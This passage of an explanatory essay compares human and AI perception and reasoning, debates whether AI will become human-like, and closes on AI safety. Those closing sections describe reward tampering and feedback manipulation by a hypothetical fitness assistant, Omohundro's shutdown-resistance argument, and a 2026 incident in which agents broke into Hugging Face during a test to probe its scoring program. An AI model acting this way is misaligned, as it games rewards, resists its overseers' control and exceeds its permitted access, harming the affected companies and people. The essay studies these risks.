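In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, testing 52 networks and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain.

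Networks trained on about a million pictures mostly did worse than people, but the best of those trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures matched or beat people. The more accurate networks also made mistakes more like people's, but only on five of the 17 kinds of picture: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and mixtures of shape and texture.

The researchers also tested which parts of training mattered. Training without labels made almost no difference when the networks being compared saw pictures altered in the same ways. The choice of training pictures mattered more than the network's design. Two copies of the same network trained on different pictures made less similar mistakes than two very different networks trained on the same pictures. This is probably because networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as recognising an object by its usual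 background.

CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions together, came closest to people overall, but no single part of it explained why. Training a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP did not make it more robust, and training one with CLIP's method gave poor results on altered pictures.

A network can have one human-like trait without having others. Networks trained to resist adversarial images relied more on shape, as people do, but performed worse with random noise. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

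Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, checked which findings in this research could be due to chance. The general difference between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

### Vision models in 2026

The remaining gap depends on how hard the pictures are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted pictures by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy. Convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers on moderately difficult pictures, but less human-like ones on very difficult pictures. Models trained on pictures and text, such as CLIP, made mistakes that resembled people's at both levels. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. The models tested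 were relatively small, and did not include the large chatbots that can now read pictures.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) included those chatbots among 45 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared their answers on 80 silhouettes with those of ten people. The people averaged 72 per cent, and 34 of the models did better. Error consistency between two people averaged 0.49. Only four models were that consistent with the group, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Of the other 30 models that were more accurate than people, half had an error consistency no higher than 78 per cent of the human figure.

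The silhouettes that are hard for people are also hard for a few leading models, though the evidence comes from only 80 pictures. The silhouettes had been public for years, so some models may have trained on them. Training on them would probably make a model look less human, because it would correctly identify silhouettes that people get wrong.

Accuracy did not determine which models resembled people, since some models from the same companies were about as accurate as the leaders but had much lower consistency. Success on silhouettes also did not carry over reliably to other tasks. For example, people can distinguish only about 6 to 12 groups of coloured points in a chart, but no type of model had a matching limit. Athreya and Malladi attribute the differences to how each model was trained, though the companies publish too little about their methods for anyone to identify the cause.

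### Training on people's judgements

Researchers can also train networks directly to behave like people. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) adjusted one network to imitate people's choices when picking the odd one out of three pictures. They then had it make the same kind of choice for a huge number of other pictures and trained several existing vision networks on the results.

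The table gives the share of new choices on which the networks agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Pictures compared | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things from very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Similar things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

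A network's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, because the network only has to predict the majority choice and individuals often differ from the majority. The largest gains came in comparisons between very different categories. Before the extra training, one network represented lizards much like certain plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards it grouped lizards with other animals. The networks also became less certain about the choices that took people longer.

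The networks' designs stayed the same, so this likeness came from data about people. Training on pictures chosen to reflect everyday human experience did not produce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had learned from a great deal of human writing, did about as well as the better vision networks did before their extra training, or slightly better. The extra training also made the networks better at recognising a new category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests.

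Linsley and colleagues found that the networks they had trained to rely on the parts of pictures that people marked also reacted to adversarial images more like people do.

### Mistakes that come from predicting text

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argues that language models make some mistakes because they learned by autoregression, which means predicting each token of a text from the ones before it. One of the paper's tests used a simple code in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The rule is the same for every message, so an unlikely sentence should be no harder to decode than a likely one.

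GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. People also misread unusual text, but someone decoding letter by letter can check each letter against the rule. McCoy and colleagues still found it remarkable that a system trained to predict text could decode such messages at all.

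In 2024 the same group tested a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The model decoded 92 per cent of the most likely messages and 47 per cent of the least likely, and it used more reasoning on the unlikely ones. Reinforcement learning had made it much better at the task without removing the effect of pretraining. That version of o1 is two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

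### Mistakes in reasoning that people make too

Predicting human text can also produce human-like mistakes. People are more likely to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the logic stays the same and only the subject changes. For example, someone might argue that all dogs need air and all poodles need air, so all poodles are dogs. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, since the same reasoning would show that all cats are dogs.

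In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind found that language models, like people, judged arguments more accurately when the logical answer agreed with what is true in the world. Also like people, the models did better on a well-known puzzle about testing a rule when the rule concerned a realistic situation rather than arbitrary symbols.

One of these models was Chinchilla, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. Pretraining on human text is therefore enough to produce the effect. The model may have copied patterns from people's reasoning, or it may have learned what is usually true, and this knowledge influenced its judgement. Either would give the same result in this test. Current models reason at length before answering and may be less prone to the effect.

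Post-training can make a model less like people in some ways, while making it better at conversation. Tatsuki Kuribayashi, Yohei Oseki and Timothy Baldwin used language models' word probabilities to predict how long people would spend reading each word, as one of the BabyLM tests does. The predictions were often worse after the models had been trained to follow instructions. A likely reason is that the answers people want from a model often differ from what they would write themselves.

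### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model behave like people. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices, wrote each experiment out as text, and trained Llama 3.1 70B further to predict the choices.

They then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. It typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Since Centaur and Llama have the same design and pretraining, the improvement over Llama came from the data on human choices.

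According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and his co-authors consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and treat its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it also shares something with the mechanisms of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects that inference. It argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no cognitive mechanism and could probably learn to predict any data with enough regularity, including data that people did not produce.

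Other critics tested Centaur. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat up to 256 digits from memory, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always choose a particular option. A person would have followed the instruction, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made in the original experiment. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat rewarded choices, without using the task description.

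The best evidence against this explanation is in the original paper. Centaur still predicted people well when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to flying carpets, or added a third option to a choice between two. It also did well on some logical reasoning problems unlike anything in its additional training. Memorised details of one experiment would not help much with these changes. But a habit of repeating successful choices would still work with a new story, so the flying carpet test does little to answer Liu and Ding. The reasoning problems are harder to explain that way, but they don't show that Centaur reaches its answers as people do.

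### An uneven profile of abilities

Current models combine expert performance with mistakes that few people would make. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, leading models still often miscounted the objects in a picture.

The counting result comes from Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*. In October 2025 they asked students on a graduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university, for questions that were easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. After checking the questions, they kept 235. The table shows the share that two older models and their successors answered correctly without access to tools.

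| Model | Text questions | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |

No model got more than 57 per cent of the 21 counting questions right. DeepSeek-V4 did particularly well at tasks that involve individual letters, but still got only 75 per cent right. Letters are difficult partly because engineers present text to the model as tokens, each of which usually contains several letters. People who read letters have no equivalent problem.

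These scores exaggerate the models' weaknesses, because the students chose questions that models had failed. Santelmo and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the same questions. But the scores show that particular failures persisted in models released months later, including GPT-5.5. Neither this test nor Athreya and Malladi's included Claude Opus 5.

When Santelmo and colleagues let models write and run programs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on the text questions rose by nine points, but GPT-5.4's fell by five. Models often wrote a correct program but gave it the wrong input, for example by miscopying the text they were supposed to analyse.

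Many of the mistakes AI models make on questions with pictures come from misreading the picture rather than from a lack of knowledge. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) analysed answers to a physics test with diagrams. Gemini 3 Flash made few mistakes, all of them in reading the diagrams. The other models' errors were also mostly visual, but they got some of the physics wrong too. Students usually have the opposite difficulty, since people learn to see where an arrow points long before they learn mechanics.

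Other weaknesses have nearly disappeared. According to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), older systems often recognised the important objects in a complicated scene but left them out of their descriptions. Newer models rarely do this, but they still misidentify things. A Gemini model, for example, mistook a lamp for a second gun.

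## What this implies for expecting human-like systems

AI systems that win mathematics medals but also mistake a lamp for a gun are hard to call either human-like or alien. Many people still expect AI to become one or the other, usually because of one of four arguments. These arguments rest on different kinds of similarity, so one can fail even if another holds.

### Networks are brain-like, so they will become human-like

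The simplest argument runs:

1. Neural networks work like brains.
2. Human brains produce human minds.
3. Therefore neural networks will develop human-like minds as they become more capable.

The brain's influence on deep learning is a weak reason to expect human-like systems. Artificial networks share little with brains beyond that origin, and even a close copy of the brain's mechanisms would not necessarily produce a human-like mind. A squirrel's brain has spiking neurons, dendrites, dopamine and a cerebral cortex, so it is far more like a human brain than any artificial network is, yet we don't expect squirrels to have human concerns such as reputation. A human mind also seems to need human drives, a human body and years of life among other people, and an engineer could reproduce the brain's way of learning without any of these.

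Richard Sutton deliberately uses the squirrel as his model. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about intelligence, but he also calls the reward function "arbitrary", since it could be winning for a chess program and nuts for a squirrel. A machine built on his principles would pursue whatever its designers rewarded, which need not be anything a person wants.

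### Networks are unlike brains, so their minds will be alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI draw the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The relevant part of their case amounts to this:

1. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a network's outputs score well, without choosing or understanding the motives that result.
2. Many different motives could produce equally good scores during training.
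3. Human motives came from a history that networks do not share.
4. Therefore a network's motives will probably be unlike human ones.

Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. People then invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection had favoured would probably not have predicted this. Similarly, a system rewarded for being helpful might come to pursue something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

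The comparison shows that good behaviour in training leaves motives uncertain. Treating a different history as evidence of a different outcome needs further argument. TD learning and dopamine neurons came to use similar signals by separate routes, and language models learn a great deal of human culture from their training text. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a pub without getting drunk. But the actor already has a mind, whereas a network starts with random weights, so imitation supplies much of whatever mind it ends up with.

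A system can be alien in some ways and not in others. For example, a network may recognise cats in a way no person does and still hold an ordinary conversation. The argument is strongest for situations that nobody can test in advance, such as how a system would act with far more power than it had in training. In those cases, it justifies serious doubt about the system's motives, but not confidence that they will be strange.

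### Networks learn from human text, so they will inherit human patterns

Another argument ignores mechanism altogether:

1. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote.
2. Predicting it well requires capturing patterns in how people think.
3. Therefore language models will reproduce those patterns, however they work inside.

This is the best supported of the four. For example, after pretraining alone, Chinchilla made reasoning errors that people also make. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, takes a similar view, calling language models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

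Which human traits a model inherits from its training text is less clear. What people write is often a poor guide to what motivates them. The text also includes the words of saints, swindlers and fictional robots, so a model that can predict them all has no single human character to inherit. Post-training then favours one way of talking over the rest, so a model's usual manner partly reflects its developers' choices.

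The argument also weakens as models learn more from practice and less from text. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games of Go, but its successor AlphaZero did not. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was very impressed that AlphaZero would give up pieces for a better position and wait a long time for the benefit. Language models now also go through a good deal of reinforcement learning, so human-like habits found after pretraining may not survive it.

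### The same tasks force the same solutions

The last argument relies on convergence:

1. People and networks face many of the same tasks.
2. Each task has only one good solution, or very few.
3. Therefore capable networks will arrive at the solutions that people use.

Sutton said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen. If only one solution exists, any successful learner will find it, whether human or network. If there are many, nothing in the method favours the one that generalises well. Nothing in the method favours the solution humans use either, which fits the mixed results from comparing networks with brains.

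People and networks also work under different limits. A brain runs on far less power and learns from far fewer words, while a large model can store many facts that a person would have to work out. Karpathy suggests that his "ghosts" may be to animals as planes are to birds. Both planes and birds need lift to fly, but planes don't need feathers or nests.

Some tasks do lead to behaviour that looks like a human motive. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once somebody has turned it off, so it might resist without any fear of death. Someone who predicted this resistance because people fear death would be mistaken about its cause, and might try to calm a fear the robot doesn't have.

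### Sutton's case for learning from experience

None of this settles how capable such systems can become. Sutton thinks their way of learning will hold them back. He told Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. An agent that learns from experience acts, observes the result and receives a reward, so it can check its beliefs as it goes. A language model gets no such check in conversation, and its weights stay the same even if the user's answer is surprising.

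Patel objected that predicting the next token and correcting the error is learning from surprise. Sutton replied that the training tokens show what the model should say, not how the world responds to what it says. Patel also pointed to the models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but thought mathematics was a special case because its consequences follow from known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

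They also disagreed about children. Sutton sees little imitation in infancy, since nobody can show a baby which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to trial and error. Even if copying is a small share of all learning, it accounts for much of the difference between what people and squirrels can build. A machine that could only absorb human culture might therefore become very capable.

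Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict agents that will gain superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. The agents they describe would differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They would learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations.
- They would act through sensors, software and machines as well as through text.
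- Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or a user's heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of an answer.
- They would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and need not reason in human terms.

Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, notes that the proposal builds on AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs by people and generated 100 million more through practice. It therefore also fits the approach that Patel defended, in which a system learns enough from human data to succeed sometimes, then improves through practice. Sutton rejected that approach because, in his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it.

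By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They explained their plans in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, an investment firm with which Sutton had been discussing investment. They mainly want to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network has already learned. One remedy is a separate step size for each weight. Suppose a new example calls for a change of 1 in two weights, one of which stores an old skill. With a shared step size of 0.1, both move by 0.1. If the network has learned to give the weight storing the old skill a step size of 0.001, that weight moves by only 0.001. Another remedy is to keep adding units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with.

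Sutton had become somewhat more generous about language models. In 2025 he had called language "just a small veneer on the surface" of intelligence, and he now put it at 20 to 25 per cent. Javed added that any amount of pretraining was fine as long as learning continued afterwards, although he thought their methods would need a new model trained from scratch. Neither has yet shown such a model competing with the leading ones.

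### Karpathy, Sutskever and LeCun

Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn by copying labelled examples, but he doubts that animals are good evidence for learning from scratch, because evolution has already prepared their brains. A newborn zebra that twitched its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, would make little progress. He considers AlphaZero weak evidence too, because Go is a small, closed environment. He therefore sees pretraining as a practical starting point, and thinks that models could transform the world even if they never become like animals.

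Karpathy was less hopeful about the near future. His view changed over time, as his remarks collected on Simon Willison's weblog show. According to Willison, Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents "just don't work" as employees, partly because they could not keep learning, and that fixing their faults would take about a decade.

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever suspected that developers choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models with excellent scores still make silly mistakes at work. His company,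 Safe Superintelligence, is looking for a better way for models to learn, so he has a stake in whether one exists.

Yann LeCun goes further and says that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen, without predicting every detail, and then use those predictions to plan. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds them. One of his arguments against language models is mathematical. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, then

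probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.001, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens but only 0.005 per cent for 10,000. Reasoning models nevertheless solve hard problems with very long chains of tokens. They can do so because most errors are recoverable, and the models often correct them. This refutes the argument, but not his separate claim that text contains too little information about the physical world.

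### What happened in 2026

Karpathy revised his opinion of agents within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he went from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80 per cent to agents in December. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically work". He still found that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. In May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so his later statements come from someone with a stake in the technology.

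He attributed the improvement to coding being well suited to reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether code works. The agents became useful without acquiring the continual learning he had found missing in October.

Mathematics has the same advantage. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a program can check step by step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Karpathy says in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* that advanced systems can now do years of expert work in weeks, but that most professionals still see only a modest benefit.

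Patel's forecast has moved too. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next. By November 2026, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expected superintelligence by 2030. He had not decided that models learn like people after all. He said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but could not do his video editor's job. (The prize rules require two years of scrutiny after publication, so no such solution is official yet.)

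The idea that AI research resembles mathematics changed his forecast. Progress is often easy to measure, for example by the loss on text the model has not seen, so models may become very good at research while remaining poor at most other work. They could then discover the learning methods they lack. Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing a measure that a system can't satisfy by cheating.

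People also disagree about the supply of training data. Javed thinks that artificial data will always depend on human experts who know what good data looks like. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from methods of filtering and generating text. AI researchers can develop these methods without being experts in the text's subject, so AI systems might take over that work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises doubts about fields where answers are hard to check, and says that learning efficiently from little data will probably need a new approach.

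Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, on progress inside Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration there. The report relies on private data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. The technologist Ramez Naam had argued in September that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, and that progress had not sped up.

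Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks they moved in the right direction but that many were only catching up with what the companies had already said, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Forecasters still disagree widely. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

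The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that a system must learn as people do to perform at an expert level. They fit Sutton's narrower claim better. Models have improved most where a program can check the answer, and they still struggle with jobs that people learn by doing. Whether that limit lasts depends largely on whether research is one of those jobs.

### Why being human-like would not make a system safe

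If Sutton succeeds, machines will learn more like animals do, but they could become very capable without having any compassion. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into two parts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). The learning part, which includes the cortex, begins life with very little knowledge and acquires it from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and concern for what others think. Nobody yet understands in detail how the brain produces the drives that make most people care about one another, so developers could copy the learning part without those drives.

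Byrnes applied this to Silver and Sutton's proposal in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). Take a fitness assistant that receives a reward for every step its user's watch records. Good advice might add 3,000 steps a day, while tampering with the record might add 30,000. If the assistant ever discovers tampering by chance, the same learning rule that reinforced good advice will reinforce tampering. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust the rewards, so that people can correct a badly chosen goal. Byrnes replies that a system learning from experience could also learn to manipulate the feedback.

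Continual learning creates a problem for testing too. Developers of today's models do most of their testing and then freeze the weights, so people use the same weights that the developers tested. Sutton considers this freezing a defect, but a model that kept learning could come to behave differently than it did in testing. He expects "corruption" to become a serious concern once digital minds can absorb what their copies have learned, because the new material could change them in ways they did not intend.

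Patrick Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful about neuroscience. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), they point out that people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly hurting themselves, understand what others mean and cooperate. They propose studying how brains do this, training networks on brain recordings, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine networks. There is some evidence for part of this. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image network to represent pictures more as a mouse's visual cortex does, which made it more resistant to noise and adversarial changes.

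However, a system that resists altered pictures could still lack good motives. Mineault and colleagues also want to learn how the brain produces its drives, which Byrnes considers most urgent. But if research reveals the brain's learning method before its social drives, it could make the system Byrnes fears easier to build.

Even a complete copy of human nature would not be enough to make a system safe. People lie, seize power and go to war. Other people of roughly equal ability, the need to cooperate, and eventual death help restrain them. A digital person could make thousands of copies of itself and would escape most of these limits, so ordinary human ambition could be much more dangerous in it than in any individual human.

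### Why it is hard to judge an unfamiliar system's motives

People guess one another's motives largely by imagining themselves in the same position. This works because they share drives, and it becomes unreliable when the other mind has a different origin. A model may be polite only because it learned which replies raters prefer, whereas a polite person has usually learned to consider others. A model that says it is afraid may be repeating what characters in its training text say. The model could still be kind or afraid, but its words alone are weak evidence of either.

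In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A human intruder would most likely have wanted money, secrets or, in a test, the answers. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked. That aim makes sense for systems rewarded for high scores in training, but few people would have guessed it from the break-in.

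Better evidence comes from changing the situation and seeing whether behaviour changes, or from altering activity inside the network, as Anthropic's researchers did with the J-space. Such tests can show what a model responds to without assuming that it has a person's reasons, but they are harder to apply to a system that doesn't exist yet. Current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice", and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well this predicts the way more powerful ones will treat people. If the niceness comes from human text, it may weaken as training relies more on practice. If it comes from post-training, it may depend on people still being able to tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good.
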